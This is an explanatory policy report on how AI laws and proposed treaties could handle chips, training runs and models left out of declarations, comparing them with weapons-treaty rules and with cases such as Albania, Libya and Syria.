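# Undeclared AI compute and models found after a declaration

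## What AI developers and states declare, and what can be missing

Some AI laws, and most proposals for international AI treaties, rely on declarations, which are formal lists of the chips, training runs or models that a rule covers, submitted by a developer or state. The authority that receives a declaration uses it to decide which sites to inspect, which models to review and which runs to ask about, so it misses anything omitted until someone finds it. A late discovery occurs when anyone finds, after a declaration, an item that should have been in it, whatever the reason for the omission. The treaty banning chemical weapons has a rule for stocks discovered late. AI poses the same problem, but chips, training runs and models are harder to list than chemical weapons.

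### Who reports what, and to whom

A declaration can cover the AI chips at a site, a training run that a developer is planning, or a finished model. Training a model means running a large amount of text or other data through a program and adjusting, step by step, the billions of numbers that determine its output. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training a large model takes a cluster, which is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. A data centre, the building that houses the chips, may contain several clusters.

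*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most complete proposal. Every organisation with thousands of high-end AI chips at its disposal would declare which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for, including the model weights, training data and code. Those are a company's most valuable secrets, so the proposal relies on technology that lets an inspector run agreed tests on the material without being able to take it away.

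The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, describes a lighter version. Before training a highly capable model, the developer would notify its own government or an international body, and the company supplying the computing power would check that notice before granting access. Two parties would then be involved in recording each run, so an accidental omission would be less likely. The check would not cover a developer that owns its chips.

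Governments have so far asked for parts of this. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from American companies on very large training runs and clusters. Companies would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions, including about their plans for the next six months and who held their models' weights, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin in *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024). The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Under a US export rule of November 2026, recipients with US headquarters can receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence but must report monthly, according to the law firm Katten in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there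 will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Under a treaty, a state would answer to other states for the companies on its territory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. By its account, most existing computing capacity is declared when a state joins, and detection is for the rest. Once inspectors find a hidden cluster, the authorities either monitor it or dismantle it. Either step deals with the hardware, but not with any model the cluster has already produced.

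### Why the rules count computation

Ideally, a rule would apply only to dangerous AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as out of reach for now, because people understand the dangers too poorly to base a definition on them, and it uses large training runs as a proxy. Most rules also use this proxy, setting a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which the rule applies. The threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up training.

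The case for using compute as the measure is mainly practical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that can be counted, located and withheld, and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Baker and colleagues note that electricity would be a poor substitute because it has so many other uses. Training compute is also convenient for developers because it combines the size of the model and the quantity of data into one number that is fairly easy to estimate.

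A compute threshold remains a proxy, and it goes out of date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Other drafts set far lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP.

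Their draft also limits hardware outside monitored sites to 16 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit for comparing clusters built from different chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster this small does not have to be monitored, but it could complete a run that needs approval. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Sixteen of them would need four years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP, but only about 15 days to reach 10^22, where approval is required.

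### Estimating the size of a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual estimate for large language models of the standard dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a developer splits the text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. About two are in the forward pass through the model, one multiplication and one addition, and about four are in the backward pass, when the program works out how to adjust the weights.

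Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under a threshold of 10^25. The total can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually used. This run would take about 105 days on 2,000 H100s at half their peak speed.

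Suppose the developer then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt scored. This takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 35 days on the same cluster. The total is now 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model has crossed the threshold without the developer starting a new model. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the first large training run as part of the same model's life, so the compute from each stage is added together.

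Deciding what to count toward the total is partly a matter of judgement. The Commission's list of what counts does not name reinforcement learning, but it includes all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. It also includes generating private synthetic data, even if some of the data is discarded, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning look much like such data, and a careful developer would count them the same way. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a separate model to score the attempts.

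Estimates also have a permitted error of 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. A model with a good-faith estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore already be over the threshold.

### Correct and complete

A declaration can be judged by two standards from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it lists everything the rule covers. For example, a declaration is incorrect if it reports half of a listed model's true compute, and incomplete if it omits one of the developer's two large clusters. A wrong compute figure can also make a declaration incomplete, if it causes the developer to leave the model off the list.

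A declaration's correctness is easier to check than its completeness because the inspector has a claim to test. Checking completeness means searching for something that no document mentions. Baker and colleagues divide that search into looking for undeclared work on declared clusters and looking for undeclared clusters. For the first, the inspector can use compute accounting, which means adding up the declared uses and comparing the sum with all the computing the cluster could have done. This doesn't work for undeclared clusters, because the inspector has no figures for them to add up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that helps only with the first search. It records all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that the declared work accounts for it, and leaves undeclared hardware out of scope.

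A cheater will use a declared cluster or a hidden one, whichever is subject to the weaker check, or both. Part of a forbidden run could use spare time on a declared cluster and the rest could run on a hidden one, with each part too small to trigger an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, for example by setting each check's threshold at half the level that matters overall.

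### Why an item may be missing

The developer may have overlooked the undeclared cluster or model. It could plausibly overlook even a large cluster, because Baker and colleagues count chips in many locations as one large cluster if a single entity controls them. Someone at headquarters has to add up the chips at every site, since no site manager sees the total.

The developer may also have known about the item but misjudged it as falling below the threshold. The counting rules above make this an easy mistake, most obviously for a team that forgets to count synthetic data it discarded.

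An item can also come into scope after an accurate declaration if a model is trained further, if the Commission uses its power to amend the threshold, or if the item's use changes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the US export rule of November 2026, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator begins to supply more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, even if no chips are bought or moved. The Vanguard USA gives that amount as roughly 750 H100s.

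Finally, the developer or the state may have concealed the item.

These reasons can be hard to tell apart in a real case. Any of them could explain the model that reached 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer decided on reinforcement learning only after finishing the first stage, the model came into scope later. If that stage was planned from the start, the developer should have counted it, because the European Commission expects an estimate of the cumulative total before the first large run begins. Leaving it out may then have been a misjudgement, a failure to add up two teams' budgets, or a deliberate attempt to stay under the threshold. The training logs could be the same in every case, and the difference would lie in what people at the company knew and when. The reason can also change over time, because an honest mistake becomes concealment once the developer notices it and doesn't disclose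 it.

### How AI differs from weapons materials

Model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied. Inspectors can weigh a kilogram of plutonium, and once they remove it, it is no longer at the site. At two bytes per parameter, the model in the example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it takes almost no effort and leaves the original untouched. An inspector who finds one copy learns little about how many others exist, and destroying that copy may achieve nothing.

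Like weapons materials, AI chips are physical and scarce, but most of their uses are lawful. A nerve agent such as sarin has almost no peaceful purpose, so a hidden stock of it is close to proof of a violation by itself. A hidden computing cluster may have been used to train a banned model or to forecast the weather. Some weapons materials, such as chlorine and reactor fuel, also have ordinary uses, but for chips peaceful use is the norm. Even the draft by Scher and colleagues, which is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, would let existing AI services keep running on monitored hardware.

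A model also remains usable after its owner sells or switches off the chips that trained it, and it can run elsewhere on far less equipment. The 200 gigabytes of weights in the example would fit in the memory of three H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A working service would need somewhat more, but a model that took 2,000 chips to train could run on well under the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Shutting down a newly found cluster prevents further training there but may not stop the use of models it has already trained.

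Undeclared AI compute or models discovered after a declaration raise several questions. How can they be found, and how can anyone establish what their owner did with them? Who is responsible, when the developer, the owner of the chips and the host state may be three different parties? Must the responsible parties report, suspend or destroy what was found, or is adding it to the declaration enough? What consequences should they face for the omission, if a miscount and a secret project can leave the same traces?

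## What weapons treaties require when an undeclared item is found

Weapons treaties handle items found after a declaration in two ways. The treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions ban these weapons, so a state that finds more of them must destroy them. Nuclear safeguards let states hold plutonium and uranium for peaceful purposes as long as inspectors can account for them, so material found late is added to the accounts and can stay in use.

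### Chemical weapons: report, secure, destroy

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare whether it has any chemical weapons, where they are and what each store contains. Article IV(9), a single sentence, requires that weapons the state discovers after its initial declaration "shall be reported, secured and destroyed" under Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex, which contains the detailed procedures. NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, the schedule that carries the treaty's articles into Indian law, reproduces this sentence.

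The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, publishes those procedures. The state's report must give the quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of the store, a site diagram and an inventory, including the calibre and number of munitions. By the time it reports, the state must have secured the store by whatever measures it considers appropriate, and it may move the weapons only for destruction. Inspectors then come promptly to identify and measure the chemicals, and can seal the stock while they count. Destruction must be essentially irreversible. The state chooses the method, but it may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits, and it normally pays for both the destruction and the inspections.

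Article IV(9) sets no deadline for the report. The deadlines for destruction in Part IV(A) all run from the treaty's entry into force in April 1997. States had ten years to destroy the most dangerous category, which includes sarin, and the longest possible extension ended in April 2012. Any sarin that a founding member finds today is therefore already overdue for destruction. The drafters foresaw this problem for states that join after the ten years, and Article IV(8) requires those states to destroy their weapons "as soon as possible", in an order that the treaty's Executive Council decides. Article IV(9) has no such provision. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains the purpose of many of the treaty's paragraphs but only restates Article IV(9).

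A state must report, secure and destroy any undeclared chemical weapons that are found, whether it had overlooked them or hidden them, and nobody has to establish intent first. Whether the original declaration broke the treaty is a separate question. Article III requires a state to declare the weapons it has, with no exception for those it doesn't know about, so on a strict reading any later find shows that the first declaration fell short. The US analysis is milder about weapons that a state left behind in another country, reading the duty as covering only the "known" ones. Article IV(9) supports the milder reading, since the drafters would hardly have written a routine procedure for something they always regarded as a violation. The milder reading doesn't protect a state that finds weapons and keeps quiet, because Article I forbids retaining chemical weapons under any circumstances.

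The clause also covers only what the state itself discovers. If another member suspects a hidden stock, it can use Article IX to request a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors to the suspected site at short notice.

These requirements apply only if the find is a chemical weapon, which the treaty defines largely by purpose. Toxic chemicals are weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds them in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is not a weapon under this definition, but the same tank at an artillery depot probably would be, as would a stock at the waterworks a hundred times larger than it could use.

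### Old, buried and dumped weapons

The rules are less strict for old chemical weapons, which the treaty defines as those made before 1925, or made between 1925 and 1946 and now too deteriorated to use. Part IV(B) of the annex, *Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, gives a state 180 days from the discovery to report their location, type, quantity and condition, as far as possible. Inspectors then check that the weapons meet the definition. The state must treat the pre-1925 weapons as toxic waste under its own laws. It must destroy the later ones as it would other chemical weapons, but the Executive Council can relax the timetable if this poses no risk to the treaty's purpose. A state also has 180 days to report weapons that another state abandoned on its territory.

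The treaty therefore sets a deadline for reporting a rusted shell from 1918 but not for reporting a usable sarin bomb. The most likely explanation is that the drafters meant the 180 days as a concession and expected states to report usable weapons much sooner.

A state may choose not to declare or destroy weapons that it buried on its territory before 1 January 1977 and that remain buried, or weapons dumped at sea before 1 January 1985. According to the US analysis, the exemption spares states a dangerous and expensive task where the weapons pose less risk to the treaty's aims. The negotiators based the dates on the most recent burials and dumping that any of them had admitted. They also set both dates years before the treaty took effect in 1997 to stop states from getting rid of stocks this way just beforehand. Digging up a buried weapon ends its exemption, and the state then has to declare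 it.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Convention gives a state four years after joining to destroy its stockpiled anti-personnel mines. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, so the first members' deadline passed in 2003. The treaty has no clause on stocks that are found later, though each state must update its stockpile report every year.

The members have filled the gap through action plans, which they adopt at a review conference every five years. The current plan, for 2025 to 2029, comes from a conference that closed on 29 November 2024, according to the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining. Action 15 of the plan, published with the treaty text in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Ending the Suffering and Casualties Caused by Anti-Personnel Mines* (2025), covers previously unknown stockpiles. A state that discovers one is to inform the convention's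 President as soon as possible, share its plans for destroying the mines, and finish destroying them within six months of the discovery. An action plan doesn't amend the treaty, so a state that took eight months would miss a political commitment, but its legal duty would still be the one in the treaty.

The plan deals separately with states that knew about their mines and failed to destroy them in time. Action 14 describes those states as "in non-compliance" and calls for a costed plan with milestones. Action 15 uses no such language. Its two indicators are the number of states that report a discovery and the share of those states that destroy the mines within six months. A state that finds mines by accident therefore has some reason to report them, since it can do so without being classed with the states that missed their deadline. If other members doubt its account, they can request clarification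 through the UN Secretary-General, and the state has 28 days to answer.

Article 7 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since 2010, requires each state to report every year by 30 April. The report must include any stockpiles discovered after the state reported that its destruction programme was complete, and its plans for destroying them. The treaty sets no separate deadline for destroying these stockpiles, and the general deadline, eight years after joining, may already have passed. The convention's Lausanne action plan covers 2022 to 2026, and members adopted a successor with 43 actions for 2027 to 2031 in September 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted*.

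### Nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most of the inspection agreements follow a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153. The state first sends a report listing all the nuclear material the agreement covers, within 30 days of the end of the month the agreement takes effect. It then reports every change in the inventory within 30 days of the end of the month the change happened or the state established it. The accounting system has a category called accidental gain for material that an operator unexpectedly finds on site.

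The model agreement does not require the state to destroy undeclared nuclear material. The state adds the material to its accounts, inspectors measure it, and it can then be used as reactor fuel. If the IAEA agrees, small amounts can stay outside routine inspection. For plutonium and other highly sensitive material, the limit is one kilogram in total per country. The IAEA estimates that a first bomb might take eight kilograms of plutonium.

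Routine inspections mainly cover declared material in declared places, so they are poorly suited to finding what a state left out. The model agreement provides for special inspections, which the IAEA can seek if it considers its information, including the state's own explanations, inadequate for doing its job. It must first consult the state, and any access to additional places needs the state's agreement. If the state objects, the dispute can go to arbitration, but in urgent cases the IAEA's Board of Governors can call on the state to act at once. These procedures can't force a state to let inspectors in, and North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

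The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997 and states can choose to accept, makes wider access more routine. The state declares much more, including fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit places on nuclear sites to check for undeclared material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any location. If the state can't provide access there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, such as samples from nearby.

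Omitting an item from the accounts is a failure to report, but the agreements leave room for judgement about how serious it is. The IAEA's Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance. If the Board finds that it is, the agency's statute requires the Board to report the matter to the UN Security Council.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Deadline | What happens to the item | Is the find itself a breach? |
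|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, Article IV(9) | A state discovers weapons after its initial declaration | None for the report; the general destruction deadlines have passed | The state reports, secures and destroys it under inspection | Not stated; the duties apply either way |
| Old chemical weapons, Part IV(B) | A state discovers weapons from before 1925, or unusable ones from 1925 to 1946 | 180 days to report | The state disposes of it as toxic waste or destroys it, depending on age | Not stated; the rule anticipates later finds |
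| Chemical weapons buried before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985 | Nothing, if the state uses the exemption and buried weapons stay buried | None | It stays where it is | No |
| Landmines, Action 15 | A state discovers a previously unknown stockpile | Notice as soon as possible; destruction within six months | The state destroys it | Not described as one, unlike a missed destruction deadline |
| Cluster munitions, Article 7 | A state discovers a stockpile after reporting its destruction programme complete | Next annual report | The state destroys it | Not stated |
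| Nuclear material, INFCIRC/153 | A state establishes that it holds material missing from its accounts | 30 days after the end of that month | The state adds it to the accounts and may keep it | A reporting failure; the IAEA's Board judges whether it is non-compliance |

Almost all of these duties begin with the state reporting its own find, so the treaty texts can't show how many finds states have left unreported, or how long states take to act on the ones they report. Evidence on both has to come from actual cases, such as Albania, Libya and Syria.

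In the treaty texts, the drafters separated what must happen to the item from whether anyone is to blame. An AI authority could do the same by requiring a developer to report and secure a newly found cluster on the first day, then spending the following months working out why it was missing from the declaration.

### Banning an item and accounting for it

A treaty that bans a weapon allows a state to hold none of it, or almost none. The state must therefore destroy any undeclared shells that are found, and the matter is settled once inspectors have watched it destroy the last one. Under an accounting system, a state may hold whatever quantity it has recorded, so an undeclared item means that the records were wrong. Adding the item corrects them only in part. If a state's accounts omitted five kilograms of plutonium, inspectors have to ask which reactor produced it and whether the same reactor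 produced more.

The two approaches also give the finder different incentives to report. A state that reports a forgotten stock of sarin must pay to destroy it, but loses nothing it could lawfully have used. Under a rule of destruction, a company that reported a forgotten cluster of 2,000 H100s would lose about $60 million of hardware, at the price given earlier. It would have a strong motive to say nothing, or to move the chips before anyone else noticed. An accounting rule removes that motive because the owner can register the chips and keep them. But cheaters then risk little, because someone who hides a cluster and is about to be caught can claim to have just found it, register it and keep using it. An accounting rule therefore needs a separate penalty for concealment, while a ban already deters cheating somewhat because the cheater loses the item.

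Weapons treaties combine bans with other controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons for most of its members, and safeguards account for the material that could be used to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but is more flexible about the factories that made them. A state must stop production at such a factory immediately and close it within 90 days. It normally has to destroy the factory, but in exceptional cases of compelling need, members can let it convert the factory to peaceful production under continuing inspection.

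### Which approach fits AI chips

Accounting suits chips better than destruction does, as with uranium, because most uses are lawful and destroying the item would waste something valuable without making anyone safer than monitoring would. The chemical treaty's test of purpose and quantity could help inspectors sort finds. A university with 200 undeclared chips and a queue of weather simulations has an amount that fits its purpose, but a small software company with 20,000 would need to explain why it has so many. This test is easier to abuse with chips than with chlorine, though, because an owner can change what a cluster does in minutes, so the use an inspector sees may have begun just before the inspection.

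The closest parallel to a cluster that has already trained a forbidden model is a chemical weapons factory. The state must stop work there, close the site, and then either dismantle it or convert it to monitored lawful use. It must also declare any chemical weapons factory it has had since 1946, even one that no longer exists, though it need not list weapons it has already destroyed. The rule on past factories is worth copying for clusters, because a model can still exist after the cluster that trained it has been dismantled.

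These deadlines suit AI clusters poorly because a cluster can keep training models until the report is due, whereas shells and barrels sit idle. At half their peak speed, 2,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days, the reporting period for old chemical weapons. With that long to report, a cluster of this size could train a model above the EU's threshold before the deadline. Even 30 days would allow 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. For a running cluster, the duty to secure it has to come first, and that duty would have to cover the work on the chips and the data leaving the building as well as the hardware.

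Declaring a newly found cluster doesn't reveal the computation it performed while it was hidden. Inspectors can weigh plutonium that a state failed to declare, but they can't measure past computation that way, so the cluster's declaration would need to include its past work and the models it produced.

### Which approach fits a prohibited model

For models, the response to a late discovery depends largely on whether crossing the threshold triggers extra duties or a ban. The model from the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10^25 FLOP but doesn't ban the model, so the developer would notify the Commission and take on the duties it should have had. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit the same model because its training used 12 times the permitted maximum. A rule requiring destruction follows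 naturally from that prohibition, but it faces three difficulties that the weapons treaties don't have.

A prohibited AI model is harder to recognise than a prohibited weapon. An expert can identify a landmine by its design and sarin by its chemistry, but a model is prohibited when the computation used to train it exceeds a threshold, and the file doesn't record that amount. Inspectors can count the parameters from the weights, but to estimate the computation they also need to know how much data the model was trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens would have used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the draft's ban. Training it on two trillion tokens would have used about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the ban, but the file would be the same size. Inspectors would need training records or technical tests to tell which model they had found.

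The landmine rule would be harder to apply to prohibited models because their weights can be copied. A state that finds 500 mines and destroys all 500 has none left from that store, but deleting one file of weights doesn't ensure that no copies remain. A rule for models would therefore have to use an approach from nuclear accounting and require the developer to list every place the weights have been and everyone who had access to them.

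The Mine Ban Convention makes an exception for the minimum number of mines that states need to train people in detection and clearance, and the Chemical Weapons Convention makes one for small amounts of the most dangerous agents for research and protective work. Researchers might want to keep a prohibited model for similar reasons, for example to study what it can do or to recognise models derived from it. But keeping even one copy of a model leaves all of its danger in place, whereas destroying all but a few hundred of a million mines removes nearly all of theirs.

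The exemption for buried weapons has no good equivalent either. It assumes that a shell left in the ground since before 1977 poses less risk to the treaty's aims, but a stored model works as well as it did when it was put away. A treaty could still exempt models trained before a certain date, as a concession to developers who broke no rule at the time. The chemical weapons negotiators' precaution of choosing a past date would matter more here, since a future date would give every developer a reason to finish its largest training run first.

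## What happened when undeclared weapons and materials were found

In eight cases since 1991, governments or inspectors have found weapons or materials that a state had failed to declare. Some of those states received foreign help and no penalty, while others faced years of sanctions or an invasion. In three cases, the holder itself reported the item. In two, a new government reported what its predecessor had hidden, and in the other three, international inspectors found the item or inferred its existence.

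### Reported by the holder

Albania joined the Chemical Weapons Convention as a founding member and declared no chemical weapons. Late in 2002, officials found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in bunkers in the hills near Tirana, most of it mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. The communist government had acquired it in the 1970s, and later governments had lost track of it. Albania declared the stock to the OPCW in March 2003. The United States paid for most of the destruction, and in July 2007 Albania became the first country to finish destroying a declared stockpile. It finished about ten weeks after the treaty's ten-year deadline, but the OPCW still congratulated it. Destruction went ahead without anyone first establishing what each person had known in the 1970s, which is how the rule on late discoveries is meant to work.

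A smaller find occurred in the United States on 1 July 2014, when staff clearing out a cold room at a government laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland, came across six vials from around the 1950s labelled variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Under arrangements overseen by the World Health Organization (WHO), only two laboratories may keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. The Bethesda staff locked the vials away and called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which moved them to Atlanta within a week and announced the find the next day. The CDC grew live virus from two of the six vials. It destroyed the vials in February 2015 in front of WHO observers.

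A forgotten AI model would have much in common with those vials. A model can be copied from one file, much as a virus can be grown from a tiny sample. The virus in the vials was still viable after about 60 years in storage. Someone found it while emptying a room for the laboratory's move to a new building, not during an inspection. Officials then searched other laboratories on the same campus and found more forgotten material, including a bottle of the poison ricin that was many decades old.

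In August 2004, South Korea reported undeclared nuclear experiments to the IAEA. It had just brought the Additional Protocol into force, which required it to declare much more about its nuclear research. Scientists at a state institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77%. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons need about 90%. Other scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. The scientists involved had always known about the experiments, but the government said that it had not known of or authorised them.

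Before the disclosure, IAEA inspectors had found traces of plutonium in samples from the 1990s, and South Korea had turned down their requests to visit the laser laboratory. Even so, in November 2004 the Board of Governors did not find South Korea non-compliant or refer the case to the Security Council. It called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign of the experiments continuing. South Korea gave inspectors the access they asked for, and in 2008 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

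### Libya's hidden shells

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, under Muammar Gaddafi, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. By early 2011 it had destroyed roughly half of it under inspection. Gaddafi's government fell later that year, and within weeks the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed that the find included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. With American, German and Canadian help, Libya finished destroying the newly declared munitions in January 2014.

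For seven years, Gaddafi's officials had cooperated in destroying the declared stock while hiding other weapons. Their cooperation was therefore no evidence that the declaration was complete. A company that answers every question about its registered clusters could also be hiding unregistered ones.

### Syria under Assad

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets carrying sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,100 people, according to a coalition of campaign groups cited by the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. An international operation destroyed the chemicals, and inspectors confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

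Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in the declaration. Assad's government amended it more than a dozen times, usually after inspectors had raised a problem. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report dated 24 May, lists 26 issues that inspectors have raised since 2014, seven of which they had resolved. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

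The strongest evidence that Syria had kept weapons back was that its forces went on using them. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the OPCW's Executive Council took this as proof that the earlier declaration and destruction hadn't covered the whole programme. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the open issues, but Syria did none of this.

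In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and that Russia, China and Iran voted against. No member had faced such a sanction before, according to Newsday. Syria kept its membership and all its duties. The penalty had little visible effect, since Assad's government still hadn't completed any of the three measures when it fell in December 2024.

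### Syria after Assad

The new government inherited the old one's obligations, because a change of government doesn't release a state from a treaty. It also let inspectors in. Besides the 26 chemical weapons sites that Syria had declared, the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others. Between March 2025 and May 2026 its teams visited more than 20 locations, took 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Syria handed over dozens of boxes of documents. Security threats forced the inspectors to leave the country for part of spring 2026.

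Identifying what had been found was slow, even with a willing government. Inspectors took samples from buried barrels in August 2025 and gave Syria the results in January 2026, which showed a chemical warfare agent. Three days later they took four more samples, and in May they reported a second agent in the same barrels. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that the OPCW already knew about, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The treaty requires a state to secure what it finds, as well as report it, to prevent losses like this.

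The largest find came at the beginning of May 2026, when a team visited undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs like those used at Al-Lataminah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used near Damascus in 2013, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026). The teams also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. At a Security Council meeting, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the find a "momentous discovery", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia's delegate objected at the same meeting to how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

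Syria amended its declaration on 15 June, about six weeks after the team arrived. Nakamitsu told the Security Council in September that Syria had added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two sites where it was storing what it had found (Al-Monitor, 2026). In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The OPCW's director-general said in a speech that this was the first destruction of chemical weapons in Syria that the organisation had verified since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency's report, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

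Three months from discovery to destruction is quick, half the time set by the landmine treaty's action plan. But the 42 bombs fell under the Chemical Weapons Convention's category for unfilled munitions and equipment, so they held no agent. Syria's own count was also higher, at 54 bombs. In November a Syrian minister described the destruction of a first "chemical missile" under OPCW supervision, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. That same month, inspectors identified more equipment that they believe Assad's programme used.

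Destroying weapons quickly can also destroy evidence that prosecutors may need. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a Council decision, made it possible, in exceptional cases, to destroy dangerous remnants where they are found. Syria has arrested 18 people over the programme, including senior officers, and their prosecution may depend on samples and records that tie particular weapons to particular attacks. The OPCW and Syria have therefore been working out how to preserve evidence before destroying anything this way. Abdulghany wants every destruction plan to include sampling and a chain of custody, which is a record of who has handled each sample. Deleting a prohibited model would raise the same problem, since its weights may be the best evidence of who trained it and on what.

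### Restoring Syria's vote before the work was done

The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, which the Council adopted by consensus, and the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances", DW reported. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all three measures from 2020 before regaining its rights. By 24 May it had completed none of them, and 19 of the 26 issues were still open at the end of June.

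Members had already prepared a way around this condition. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which the annual conference adopted in November, let the Council decide for itself, taking account of any progress. Abdulghany describes this as an exceptional path for Syria alone. He also stresses that the July decision does not accept the declaration as complete or affect anyone's criminal responsibility.

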